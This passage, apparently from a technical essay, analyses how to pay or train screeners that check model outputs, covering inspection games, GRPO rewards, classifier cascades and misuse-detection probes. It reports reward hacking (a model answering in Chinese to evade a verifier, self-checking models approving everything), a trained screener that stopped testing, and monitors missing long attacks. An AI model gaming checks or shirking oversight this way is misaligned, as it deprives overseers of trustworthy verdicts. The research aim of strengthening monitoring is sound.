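where *k* measures how informative the check is. For self-consistency, *k* falls below 1 only to the extent that careful annotators contradict themselves. For expert checks, it also falls when people's preferences differ.

Suppose 70% of people prefer the first answer in every pair, and experts are divided in the same way. A fully careful annotator then agrees with the expert 58% of the time, compared with 50% for one who answers at random, and *k* is only 0.16 for an expert check. If careful annotators repeat their own answer 95% of the time, *k* is 0.9 for self-consistency. The number of checks needed for a given precision is roughly proportional to 1/*k*², so an expert would have to check about 30 times as many pairs as a self-consistency test would need.

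Liu and colleagues estimated how many expert checks it would take to tell fully careful annotators from partly careless ones on four real datasets. On three of them, even an ideal test needed 100 to 500 checked pairs per annotator. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear winner. Checking a few hundred of the 1,000 pairs an annotator might label each week would be impractical. Testing annotators' self-consistency generally worked better in these calculations, which used preference models as stand-ins for human opinion and assumed a rate at which careful annotators contradict themselves.

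The result doesn't carry over to screening, because a careless screener may not answer at random. A screener that passes everything is perfectly consistent, as is a model that always gives the same answer to the same input. Subtracting chance agreement would expose the screener that passes everything, but not one that flags every long output. Judging whether an output is faulty also usually depends less on taste than choosing a preferred answer does, so expert verdicts are more informative in screening than in preference comparisons.

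### Using two screeners to catch more faults

A second screener can also find faults that the first one misses, if the reviewer has time to check the extra flags. The table assumes that every screener is careful and counts only the cost of its effort, not any rent.

| Arrangement | Reviews | Misses | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screener | 670 | 20 | $27,700 |
| Two, review if either flags, independent errors | 1,154 | 2 | $15,535 |
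| Two, review if either flags, identical errors | 670 | 20 | $28,700 |
| Two, review only if both flag, independent errors | 187 | 38 | $41,865 |
| Three, review if any flags, independent errors | 1,598 | 0.2 | $19,175 |

If the screeners' errors are independent, adding a second screener nearly halves the daily cost. Adding a third is not worthwhile, because the harm from its extra false flags outweighs its benefit. If the two screeners make identical errors, the designer pays for the second without any benefit.

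Two screeners on one output may also rely on each other. If either flag triggers a review and one screener is careful, the other's reading reduces the chance of missing a fault from 10% to 1%, compared with 100% to 10% for a screener working alone. If the designer charged both screeners for every fault they both missed, the charge would have to be ten times as large to motivate the same effort as from a lone screener. Paying each screener for its own flags avoids this, provided neither can see the other's answers. Under correlated agreement, a screener that could copy its careful partner would earn $0.44 per output without reading anything.

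### When duplication costs less than random review

Reviewing random passes from a careful screener costs $4,665 for each miss found, because only 20 of its 9,330 passes are faulty. Suppose a second careful screener reads all those passes instead, mixed in with its ordinary work, and the reviewer judges only the ones it flags. The reading costs $933, and reviewing the 484 flagged passes costs $4,835. If the screeners' errors are independent, this finds 18 misses at about $320 each.

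The saving shrinks as the screeners' errors become more alike. Let *x* be the share of the first screener's misses that the second one flags, *y* the share of sound passes that it flags, and *r* the cost of a review. Duplication finds misses more cheaply than random review when, to a close approximation,

*x* − *y* > *c* / *r*.

If reading costs $0.10 and a review costs $10, the second screener has to flag missed faults only one percentage point more often than sound passes. If the designer also has to pay rent, which raises the cost of reading to $0.22, the required difference is 2.2 points. Duplicating every pass is worth the cost only if the second screener catches about 28% of the misses, assuming it still flags 5% of the sound passes.

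Duplication is a less reliable way to count misses than random review. If the reviewer confirms 180 faults from each of two independent screeners, and 162 of these are the same faults, the designer can estimate the total as 180 × 180 / 162, or 200. If the screeners share all their errors, both find the same 180 faults and the estimate is 180, which implies that they missed nothing. Random review doesn't have this bias, so even a designer who relies on duplication needs some random review.

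Planted faults can show whether two screeners' errors are independent before the designer pays for much duplication. If both screeners see the same 190 planted faults, each will miss about 19. They will have about two misses in common if their errors are independent, and all 19 if their errors are identical.

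## Turning payments into training rewards for a model screener

The payments derived so far give an employee or vendor a reason to check outputs carefully. If the designer trains the screener instead of hiring it, the same amounts can serve as rewards, the numbers a training algorithm uses to make some behaviours more likely and others less likely. Rewards cost nothing, which removes several constraints on the earlier schemes. But a reward affects a model only through the training algorithm, and the producer is often learning at the same time.

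### Rewards without a wage bill

Reward shaping means adjusting agents' rewards during training so that they behave as the designer wants. Ivanov and colleagues object that it assumes control over every agent's training and ignores the cost of intervening, which is unrealistic when different organisations run the agents. They instead use contracts whose payments cannot be negative, a constraint called limited liability. A designer who trains their own screener does control its training, so this constraint no longer applies.

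The franchise contract, which few employees could bear, then becomes practical because a $1,000 penalty can't bankrupt a model. The designer can set the screener's reward to minus the designer's own costs, which are $10 for each flag, $1,000 for each miss and $0.10 for each careful reading. In the version of the running example with 800 slightly odd outputs, this reward favours reading everything and flagging whatever has more than a 1% chance of being faulty, so effort and routing no longer conflict. The designer also pays no rent. The pipeline costs $23,700 a day plus the cost of training, compared with $25,000 under the cheapest contract.

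The designer still needs to know which passes were misses, so the training outputs must have known answers, or a reviewer must check some of the passes. If the reviewer checks only a small random share, penalties are rare and must be large. A model isn't risk-averse, but such penalties make the training signal noisy. When this noise is the main limit on learning, halving the review rate means training on about twice as many outputs to learn the same amount, so the number of reviews hardly changes.

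### Giving effort a meaning

A model in training learns to save effort only if its reward penalizes effort, so the designer has to decide how to measure it. Tokens are the obvious unit, though the designer could also count tool calls or tests written. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, compares a quick verdict of at most 10 tokens with a reasoned one of up to 8,192. Models that always reason before answering can't give the quick verdict because they use up the 10 tokens first.

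If the designer charges for tokens, the charge should be close to their actual cost. The franchise reward leaves a wide margin for error. Careful screening costs $2.67 an item before effort and flagging everything costs $10, so careful screening remains the best strategy until the token charge exceeds about $7.33 an item. The smallest bonus and charge leave no margin, and any token charge above $0.10 an item would make carelessness more rewarding.

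If effort carries no penalty, any bonus and charge in the right ratio favour careful reading, but the model still has to learn how to read carefully. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), which trains a model to check images against prompts, warns that a model can easily exploit a reward for the verdict alone by guessing or following superficial patterns. Its baseline also rewards the model for writing out an analysis first, whether or not the analysis is right.

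A better measure is work that is hard to do without examining the output. In the coding experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, the screener must write a test that the producer's program fails. Where no such test exists, the designer can train the screener to imitate good reviews before rewarding its verdicts. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared judges trained this way with judges trained by reinforcement learning alone, and found that the imitating judges needed access to the reasoning of the stronger judge they were copying.

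### How a training algorithm can cancel the bonus

Agarwal and colleagues train both models with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm that samples several responses to the same item and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The original version also divides each score by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can undo the effect of a carefully chosen bonus and charge.

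Suppose the screener judges one faulty output several times, flags it in a share *q* of those attempts and gets a bonus *B* for each flag. The average reward is *qB* and the standard deviation is *B*√(*q*(1 − *q*)), so the score for a flag is

(*B* − *qB*) / (*B*√(*q*(1 − *q*))) = √((1 − *q*) / *q*).

The bonus cancels out, and so does the charge for a false flag on a sound output. A designer who set the bonus at 99 times the charge would in effect be rewarding accuracy, and the screener would learn to flag only outputs that were more likely faulty than sound. In the running example, even the outputs that a careful screener flags are faulty only 27% of the time, so the screener would learn to pass most of them.

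The designer can leave out the division, or adjust the mix of training outputs instead of using the bonus. Raising the share of faulty outputs from 2% to two thirds multiplies the odds of a fault by about 98. An output that looks 1% likely to be faulty in use then looks about 50% likely to be faulty in training, which is the threshold an accuracy reward sets. The cancellation is exact only if each group contains just two different rewards. Agarwal and colleagues' screener can get several, including a penalty for invalid tests, so the sizes of its rewards still matter.

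The mix of examples also matters in practice. *CoVerRL* (2026) trains a model to solve problems and verify solutions without labelled answers, treating the majority answer as correct. When it tested an earlier training method for comparison, the verifier ended up rejecting every solution. Training on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions was one of two changes that prevented this.

Unequal rewards can shift the threshold when the training algorithm preserves their sizes. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter critic to judge solutions to mathematics problems. A reward function that favored rejecting solutions when the critic was unsure made its approvals more reliable, but it approved fewer of the correct solutions. A reward function that favored approving solutions when the critic was unsure had the opposite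 effect.

### When the producer is learning too

A screener trained on a fixed set of outputs faces a fixed base rate of faults, but a producer that is also in training may make fewer faults when it is likely to be caught and more when it isn't. This is a problem for the franchise reward, which favours passing everything once the producer makes fewer than about seven faults a day, because careful reading then costs more than it saves. Passing everything would be right if the fault rate stayed low, but the rate may rise once the screener stops reading carefully.

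Agarwal and colleagues analyse this problem as a game between the producer and the screener. The producer gives a sound or a faulty answer. It gets *r*<sub>M</sub> if an audit finds a fault and a higher amount, *r*<sub>A</sub>, otherwise. A faulty answer also brings it a benefit Ω, whether or not the fault is caught. Ω stands for whatever else in training favours faulty answers, such as approval for a plausible guess. The screener's *r*<sub>catch</sub>, *r*<sub>fp</sub> and *r*<sub>audit</sub> are the catch reward, false-flag cost and audit cost described earlier. In this simple version, an audit always shows whether the answer is faulty.

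The producer does better with a sound answer if the expected penalty, the chance of an audit times (*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>M</sub>), is larger than Ω. The screener does better to audit if enough answers are faulty. The game is in equilibrium when neither can gain by changing its behaviour, which happens when

share of sound answers = (*r*<sub>catch</sub> − *r*<sub>audit</sub>) / (*r*<sub>catch</sub> + *r*<sub>fp</sub>),

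share of answers audited = Ω / (*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>M</sub>).

Each share depends on the other party's rewards. With a catch reward of 1, a false-flag penalty of 0.5 and an audit penalty of 0.2, the share of sound answers is 0.8 / 1.5, or 53%. Raising the catch reward to 2 increases this to 1.8 / 2.5, or 72%. Reaching the running example's 98% would take a catch reward of 34.5.

Punishing the producer more makes the screener audit less often but leaves the share of sound answers unchanged, because the heavier penalty only makes up for the rarer audits. If Ω is 0.3 and the penalty gap *r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>M</sub> is 1, the screener audits 30% of answers, and doubling the gap halves this to 15%. Economists call this result the paradox of penalties in inspection games, the standard models of inspectors and potential offenders. Agarwal and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in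 which heavier punishment did reduce inspection, as the theory predicts, but offenders responded to the penalty more than predicted. They therefore treat the behaviour of trained models as something to measure rather than derive from the formula.

An unreliable reviewer limits how high the catch reward can be set. Take the error-prone reviewer from earlier, which confirms 90% of faults and 5% of sound answers, and keep the same false-flag and audit costs. If the catch reward is above 13.5, the expected reward from false confirmations exceeds those costs, so the screener gains by sending every answer to the reviewer, even if all of them are sound. With a perfect reviewer, the calculated limit was 34.5.

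Even with a perfect reviewer, fixed rewards don't lead the two models to the equilibrium. When the producer is reliable and the screener isn't auditing, the producer gains by giving faulty answers. Once faulty answers are common, the screener gains by auditing. Frequent audits then make sound answers more rewarding for the producer, and when nearly all answers are sound, the screener gains by auditing less, so the cycle starts again. If each model adjusts gradually in proportion to what it would gain, a short calculation shows that the share of faulty answers and the share of answers audited circle the equilibrium without getting closer to it. The designer would prefer sound answers and rare audits, but that is not an equilibrium, because an unaudited producer gains from faulty answers.

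### Changing the rewards during training

Agarwal and colleagues respond by changing the rewards during training. They first set a value for each outcome according to its worth to the designer: 1 for a sound answer that the screener does not flag, 0.5 for a caught fault, 0.1 if the producer declines to answer, −0.3 for a false flag and −1 for a miss. They use these values to judge the result of training, and neither model receives them as its reward.

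The rewards come from eight profiles. One encourages flagging, for example, by adding 1.7 for a catch and deducting 0.55 for most false flags, while another adds 0.75 and deducts 1.7. A controller chooses one profile and holds it fixed while the producer trains against a frozen screener and then the screener trains against a frozen producer. The controller then measures the pair's value to the designer on fresh tasks and chooses again, using Thompson sampling. For each profile, it keeps an average of past results, weighted towards recent ones. It draws a random score around each average, with a wider spread for profiles it has tried less, and picks the profile with the highest score. This favours profiles that have worked well while continuing to try others.

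In the main experiment, both models started as Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a small open-weight coding model. The producer wrote a program or declined, and the screener wrote one test or declined. Training ran for 80 rounds on about 3,600 programming tasks. Agarwal and colleagues ran each method with a single random seed.

With the controller, the share of held-out samples in which the producer attempted an answer and got it wrong fell from 0.619 to 0.286. The share ended at 0.608 with simple fixed rewards of 0 and 1, at 0.598 with the default profile fixed throughout, and at 0.622 when only the producer trained. On 400 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming-contest problems, the share was 0.5675 with the controller and 0.8400 with the 0 and 1 rewards.

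Most of this improvement came from the producer declining to answer. When the researchers prevented the trained producer from declining, it failed 85% of the LiveCodeBench tasks, about the same as the untrained model. It had learned well which tasks to avoid, since it failed 99% of those it would otherwise have declined. Declining those tasks is useful, but the producer had not become better at programming, and it solved fewer LiveCodeBench tasks overall than the one trained on simple fixed rewards.

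The controller's pair was also worth less to the designer on LiveCodeBench than that pair or the untrained one. Agarwal and colleagues' explanation is that what the producer learned about when to decline did not suit the harder tasks. The value table may also have contributed, because it gives 0.5 for a wrong answer that the screener catches but only 0.1 for declining. If the screener catches more than about 73% of wrong answers, even an attempt with a 1% chance of success is worth more than declining. A designer who pays $10 for each review should include that cost in the table.

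It is also unclear how much the controller's choices mattered. Over the 80 rounds, it used each profile between 8 and 11 times, which is close to rotating through them at random, and its final estimates of their values were all between 0.26 and 0.28. The experiment suggests that varying the rewards was better than fixing them, but the researchers didn't compare the controller with a random rotation. In another test, again with one seed per schedule, changing the rewards half as often worked better and changing them twice as often worked worse.

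### What happened to the screener

Under the default profile, a trained screener can stop testing almost entirely. The profile rewarded the screener with 1 for a catch and penalized it by 1 for most false flags, 0.15 for a test that missed a fault and 2 for an invalid test. There was no penalty for declining to test a faulty program. Partway through training with this profile held fixed, the screener declined to test 99.7% of programs.

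Agarwal and colleagues say that auditing stopped being worthwhile once correct programs became common. But about 60% of held-out samples were still wrong at the end of that run, and in the simple game auditing has a positive expected reward at that fault rate under these rewards. A better explanation may be that good tests are hard to write. If a test exposes only 20% of faulty programs, the screener gains an average of 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.15, or 0.08, on a faulty program, and a 4% risk of writing an invalid test is enough to cancel that. Declining carries no penalty, so it becomes the safest choice for a screener that hasn't learned to write good tests.

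Further training does little to correct a screener in this state, because GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of responses. If the screener declines to test 99.7% of the time, only about 2.4% of groups of eight responses contain a test. A designer should therefore penalise passing a known fault from the start, and monitor the flag rate during training instead of waiting for the final evaluation.

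With the controller, the screener did improve. Agarwal and colleagues paired producers and screeners from different stages of training and measured the value of each pair. The untrained pair scored −0.053. The score rose to 0.085 with only the screener fully trained, 0.176 with only the producer fully trained, and 0.213 with both. Almost all of the screener's improvement came in the first quarter of training. A 3-billion-parameter screener trained alongside the 7-billion-parameter producer reached 0.17, which is encouraging for designs that depend on a first stage that uses little compute.

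### Verdicts less clean than a test run

In these experiments, a computer could immediately run the screener's test and check the producer's program. Few other verdicts are as clear-cut, and even test suites make mistakes. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found that the suites used in training accept the same wrong programs every time. The suites inflated measured reward by 8.37 percentage points, with no matching improvement on held-out tests.

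Training can amplify such consistent mistakes, because the model learns to exploit them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested an extreme case in which the verifier rejected every answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and another inserted repetitive words that confused the language detector. Similarly, if a reviewer always confirms flags on a certain kind of sound output, the screener would learn to flag that kind. Averaging more verdicts doesn't help when the reviewer makes the same mistake each time.

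For this reason, outputs with known answers are better training material than the reviewer's verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a critic on problems with known answers, rewarding it in one setup for assessing them correctly and in another for persuading a judge model to reach the right verdict. Progress was slow in the second setup. The researchers didn't establish why, but they suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy or too hard to change.

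### When the screener and producer share weights

Using one model for both roles saves memory, but training can then raise the rewards for both roles without improving the work. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes a model that generates responses and then checks them against a list of requirements. Its reward can rise because the responses improve or because the checks become more lenient. Without a safeguard, the model ended up approving almost everything, and its score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, fell by about 19 points over 400 training steps.

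*V₁* (2026) warns that a model rewarded for both producing solutions and recognising wrong ones may start producing empty or obviously wrong solutions, because those are the easiest to recognise. A catch bonus creates the same incentive whenever the screener can influence the producer. Giving the two models separate weights removes the direct link, and rewarding the producer only for correct work discourages it from supplying easily caught errors.

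Rewarding the effect of the check instead of the final result also helps. *ReCrit* (2026) trains a critic whose comments lead to a revised answer. Rewarding a correct final answer had little effect. The largest early gain came from distinguishing whether the criticism repaired a wrong answer, left it wrong, preserved a right answer or damaged it. Ye recommends separating the same four combinations of first and final report when paying an analyst.

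### Do language models withhold costly effort?

The experiments so far shaped behaviour through training. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested whether existing models would give up points to make an effort that mostly benefits another agent. In the basic version, two agents each have a case with several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which. Each agent can either do a local task worth 0.35 points, or skip it and lose a further 0.10 points to learn the unsafe option in the other's case. It can then post an anonymous warning before both agents make their final choices. The team succeeds only if both choose correctly.

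Malenfant tested fourteen open-weight and four commercial models, then studied five of them more closely. In this second experiment, the other agent followed a script, so that the team succeeded if and only if the model made the query. Success was worth 1 point in total, of which the model got a share α. With a query cost *k* between 0 and 0.40, querying cost the model at most 0.75 and so always benefited the team. It benefited the model itself only when

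α > 0.35 + *k*.

Each model made 3,015 decisions across 67 combinations of share and cost. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which the model chose to query. The last column comes from the basic game with two unscripted agents.

| Model | Querying loses it points | Break-even | Querying gains it points | Basic game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 44.4% |
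| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.3% | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 70.2% | 79.3% | 99.5% | 51.1% |
| Fable 5 | 97.9% | 100% | 100% | 26.7% |

Two of the five models withheld the effort every time it would have lost them points, while Fable 5 withheld it only 2.1% of the time. Every model answered at least 99.7% of questions about the payoffs correctly, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the difference. In their explanations, Fable 5 and sometimes Opus acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first, though a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its choice.

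A frozen screener may therefore respond to incentives if its prompt describes them. Offering Sol or Nemotron points for careful work might change their behaviour without training, but telling them that they lose points for checking could make them stop checking. These results come from short games with explicit scores, so they may not carry over to long screening jobs in which nobody mentions a score.

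The last column gives designers a further reason for caution, because a model that makes an effort in one setting may not do so in another. In the basic game, querying earns more than the local task only if the other agent queries more than 90% of the time, so a model that expects less cooperation does better not querying. Fable 5, the most generous model in the scripted version, queried only 26.7% of the time here. Fable 5 and Muse each broke the required format in about half of their responses, so part of Fable 5's drop may reflect trouble with the rules.

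### Rewarding the check instead of the score

Malenfant also used GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites a model's prompt to raise its score. Muse's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In the games used for optimisation, the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one. The new prompts instructed the model to avoid that option, so it could succeed without querying. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the pattern and to zero when he reversed it. A screener trained on recognisable planted faults could similarly learn to spot the planted pattern and then miss faults that lack it.

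His remedy, called CREDIT, builds sets of games that look identical to the agents but have different unsafe options, so no rule based on appearance can solve them all. It credits a query only if querying beats the best alternative in every version. With prompts optimised by CREDIT, Muse and Opus queried every time and succeeded in every game, even after the pattern changed. The three smaller open-weight models also shared more information than under GEPA, but still often failed to use it.

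A designer can build similar tests for a screener from pairs of outputs, such as a faulty program and its corrected version, and reward the screener only if it flags the faulty one and passes the corrected one. A screener gets no reward if it passes everything, flags everything, or follows a surface rule that gives both outputs the same answer. Random flagging succeeds on at most 25% of pairs, while the careful screener in the running example succeeds on 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%, if its errors are independent.

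However, the pair reward doesn't set the right threshold for flagging. The designer wants the screener to flag the 800 odd outputs too, but a screener that does so has a hit rate of 96% and a false-flag rate of 13%, so it succeeds on only 83.5% of pairs. The designer can use pairs to teach the screener to read, then train it on the real costs of reviews and misses to set the threshold.

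## Designing the cascade so that the screener has less to hide

So far, the screener has chosen whether to flag or pass each output, and the designer has paid or trained it to choose well. The designer can instead have the screener only score how likely each output is to be faulty, and use fixed rules to select which outputs the reviewer sees. Below, "cascade" means a pipeline of this kind.

### A cascade step by step

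Suppose a classifier reads an output and returns a score of 1.5%. In the running example, the designer sets the threshold at 1% if the scores are accurate probabilities. The score is above that, so the pipeline sends the output to the reviewer. It would pass an output that scored 0.1%, unless a random draw picked it for review. The pipeline stores the score, the threshold, the result of the draw and any verdict. The designer regularly checks whether the scores still match the fault rates, and adjusts the scores or the threshold if they don't.

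Let *E* be the share of outputs above the threshold and *H* the share of faults above it. If scoring costs *c*, a review costs *r*, a miss costs *L* and the pipeline reviews a random share ρ of the rest, the expected cost per item is

*c* + *r*[*E* + ρ(1 − *E*)] + *L*π(1 − *H*)(1 − ρ).

The table assumes that the scores are as informative as careful reading and also cost $0.10 each. They sort the day's outputs into the same three groups as before: 670 with a fault rate of about 27%, 800 odd-looking ones at 1.5%, and 8,530 at about 0.1%.

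| Outputs sent to review | Reviews a day | Misses a day | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 2% | 670 | 20 | $2.77 |
| Score above 1% | 1,470 | 8 | $2.37 |
| Score above 1%, plus 1% of the rest | 1,555 | 7.9 | $2.45 |
| The 1,000 highest scores | 1,000 | 15 | $2.61 |
| The 909 highest scores, plus 1% of the rest | 1,000 | 16.3 | $2.73 |

The second row comes to $23,700 a day, the same as for a screener trained on the designer's own costs.

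The last two rows apply when the reviewer can handle only 1,000 items a day. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) includes such a rule, which checks everything above a score threshold and 0.05% of the rest, for a total of 1%. To use a budget *b* this way, the designer sets the threshold so that a share (*b* − ρ)/(1 − ρ) of outputs lies above it. When the budget is full, random reviews replace reviews of odd outputs, which are much more likely to be faulty than randomly chosen ones. In the example, this adds about $1,200 a day in damage, so a manager under pressure may be tempted to cut the random share first.

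When estimating these costs, the designer has to count reviews and misses under the same rule. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) distinguishes two consistent rules. Under the first, the second stage checks the items the first stage flagged, and an item stays flagged only if both stages flag it. Under the second, the second stage checks the items the first stage passed, and a flag from either stage is enough. The paper describes an earlier implementation that combined the cost of the first rule with the decisions of the second. In the running example, that mistake would give 670 reviews, no misses and a cost of $0.77 an item.

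A cascade isn't worth building if the first stage's scores are poor. *WebOverlay* (2026) tested cheap first stages for a model that detects overlays on web pages, using 2,364 pages. Halving the traffic to the main model lost about a third of the true cases. The paper recommends running the main model on every page and using the cascade only to limit costs at peak load. With a first stage that poor, the running example would cost about $11.70 an item, compared with $10 for reviewing everything.

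### Cascades in production

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published figures for cascades that screen for misuse of their models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes one in which the first-stage classifier costs about a third as much to run per exchange as the second. The first stage reads every exchange between a user and the model and sends on only about 10% of them, so it accounts for about 77% of the total cost.

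This cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single classifier it replaced. But the updated second-stage classifier would have used three times less by itself, so cascading contributed a factor of only about 1.8.

The next version greatly reduced the compute needed for the first stage by using a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations the monitored model already produces. This version used about one-fortieth of the compute of the original single classifier and flagged 0.05% of production traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra compute at roughly 1% of that needed to run Claude Opus 4.0.

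These are a company's figures for its own system. The 0.05% also doesn't measure misses in live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the first-stage threshold to flag the vast majority of examples from internal tests, which may not include every kind of misuse that occurs in practice.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that applies two thresholds to a probe's score to detect prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. The probe's classification is final when its score is very low or very high, and the prompts in between go to a language model. Running the probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as running the language model. When the pipeline referred 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, its error rate was lower than that of either classifier alone. A setting that cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on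 every prompt also had a lower error rate than Flash. The error bars were wide and mostly overlapped, so the ranking is uncertain. The work informed the misuse probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

An upper threshold could also save reviews in the running example. Suppose withholding a sound output costs $50. A $10 review is then worthwhile only if the output has more than a 20% chance of being sound, so the pipeline could block anything with a score above 80% without review. But the designer would need to review a random share of these outputs too, because it would otherwise get no verdicts on them.

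### Choosing the outputs that a review would change

Many cascades send the outputs about which the first stage is least certain to the second stage. This can waste money, because the second stage may be no better at judging those outputs. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, train a second probe to predict how much an expert model would improve the result. If *y* is the correct label for an input *x*, the value of delegating to the expert is

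*v* = *P*<sub>expert</sub>(*y* | *x*) − *P*<sub>probe</sub>(*y* | *x*).

The value of consulting the expert is positive if the expert gives the correct label a higher probability than the first probe does. In one example, the first probe correctly rated a query about a wrist scan as low-stakes, with some uncertainty. The expert assigned a probability of nearly 1 to the query being high-stakes, so consulting it would have introduced an error. The second probe predicted a negative value, so the pipeline kept the first probe's rating.

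If the expert is always right and the first probe's score *p* is an accurate probability, the expected value is 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is highest when *p* is 50%, so ranking by value is the same as ranking by uncertainty. The second probe helps when experts make mistakes or scores are badly calibrated. In the running example, where a miss costs far more than an unnecessary review, the second probe should be trained to predict how much money a review would save.

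Pona and colleagues tested their method on four datasets of high- and low-stakes queries. The probes read activations from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and the stronger of two experts was a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. When the pipeline could consult the expert on 35% of inputs, choosing those inputs with their method gave accuracy 2.8 percentage points higher than choosing the most uncertain ones.

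The advantage was 6.6 points with a weak expert that was worse on average than the first probe. The method sent only about 35% of inputs to this expert, even when the budget allowed 80%. The second probe's predictions had a rank correlation with the true value of only 0.33 for the strong expert and 0.57 for the weak one.

### Guarantees on budget and risk

The same method can guarantee that the pipeline stays within its budget. Pona and colleagues use a separate calibration sample to test thresholds in order, starting with the most cautious. For each one, they test the hypothesis that it would send too many inputs to the expert, and they stop at the first threshold for which they can't reject it. They then choose the threshold with the best measured performance among those that passed.

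Suppose the designer of the running example wants to review no more than 10% of outputs and accepts a 10% chance of choosing a threshold that sends more than that to review. With a calibration sample of 1,000 outputs, a threshold passes the test if it flags no more than 87 of them. The gap between 87 and 100 allows for chance variation in the sample. The designer can run this test without knowing which outputs are faulty.

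Pona and colleagues checked the budget guarantee on 500 random splits of their data, with a budget of 30% and the same 10% allowance for failure. The full method exceeded the budget on 3% of splits with the strong expert and 4% with the weak one.

They also reversed the problem, requiring at least 80% accuracy with as few expert calls as possible. The threshold chosen using their test fell short of 80% in 5.6% of trials, compared with 43.6% when they accepted any threshold that reached 80% on the calibration sample. But the tested thresholds consulted the expert on 45% of inputs, while the untested ones did so on 21%, and in a third of trials no threshold passed the test.

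An accuracy guarantee is of little use when faults are rare. In the running example, a screener that passes everything is already 98% accurate. The designer should instead limit the share of faults among the passes. Showing with 95% confidence that this share is below 0.2% requires about 1,500 randomly chosen passes without a single fault, which cost $15,000 to review. With the 1% threshold, only 0.09% of passes are faulty, but a sample of that size would still contain at least one fault about three quarters of the time, and the designer would then need a larger sample.

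All these guarantees assume that the calibration data resemble the outputs the pipeline will process. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) makes the same assumption when it sets a threshold for a safety monitor. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which studies image classifiers, points out that such a guarantee covers the average error rate in a population but not individual images or arbitrary changes in the data. A producer's outputs can change from week to week during training, so the pipeline's designer would have to recalibrate often.

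Kramár and colleagues show how badly a classifier can fail on unfamiliar inputs. They trained most of their probes on short prompts and then tested them on other kinds. The table gives results for Flash and three of those probes.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |
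| Selected new probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Ordinary attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Simple linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |

The attention probe missed 10% of the short attacks but 88% of the long ones. Its weighted error barely reflects this, because the weights count a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. In the running example, a miss counts 100 times as much as an unnecessary review, so thresholds copied from such a system would be a poor choice. The selected probe was trained only on short prompts but handled long ones well because of its design.

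*Escalate or Close* (2026) found a similar problem in detecting attacks on websites. A fast model called Jev caught 99% of one type of attack that was absent from its training. When a cheaper first stage forwarded only the 20% of traffic it ranked highest, the share caught fell to 79% with one trained first stage and 19% with another. With a first stage built from rules and trained on no attacks, the cascade caught at least 89% of every type held out of training, but only 73% of recent real exploits, compared with 98% for Jev alone. A first stage can therefore stop the second from catching new kinds of faults that it would have recognised.

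### Where the incentive problem moves

A frozen classifier, like the filter in Claude Code, can't withhold effort, but the people who train, select and update it can. A team under pressure to cut review costs may choose the version that flags the fewest outputs, then justify the choice with a calibration sample full of faults that are easy to catch. The designer can reduce this risk by having someone outside the team collect the sample and set the threshold.

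Updates can also unintentionally make a classifier worse. The reviewer mostly judges flagged outputs. If the team labels every unreviewed pass as sound when it retrains the classifier, the new version learns to pass the faults the old one missed. If the first version catches 90% of faults, and each later version catches 90% of the faults its predecessor caught and no others, the share caught would fall to 81% after one update and 59% after four. The reviewer would still confirm many of the flags, so the team might not notice the decline from the log of flags. The team can avoid this by leaving unreviewed passes out of the training data and giving extra weight to the randomly reviewed ones.

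A vendor can still secretly run a cheaper model than the one it agreed to, but numerical scores make this easier to detect than bare flags do. At the start of the contract, the designer can have 2,000 outputs scored for $200, then mix a few of them into each later day's work. The agreed classifier should return almost exactly the same scores, while a cheaper one usually won't. A vendor that stored its old inputs could look up the earlier scores, so the designer should also compare new scores with new verdicts.

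A vendor that also controls the routing has more room to serve its own interests. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (Mahmood, 2026) models a provider with a standard and a reasoning model, and a user who may give up if the answers are slow or wrong. The provider wants to minimize its computing costs and its losses from users who leave. The routing that is best for the provider can differ from what the user would prefer, particularly when the model that is better for the user costs the provider more per solved task. If users are unlikely to cancel, the provider can gain by slowing its models down so that people use them less.

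Mahmood assumes that users know the routing policy and notice when an answer fails. A customer who buys screening sees few of the misses, so the risk of losing that customer is an even weaker incentive for the vendor to route well than it is in Mahmood's model. This is a good reason for the designer to keep control of the threshold and choose the reviewer.

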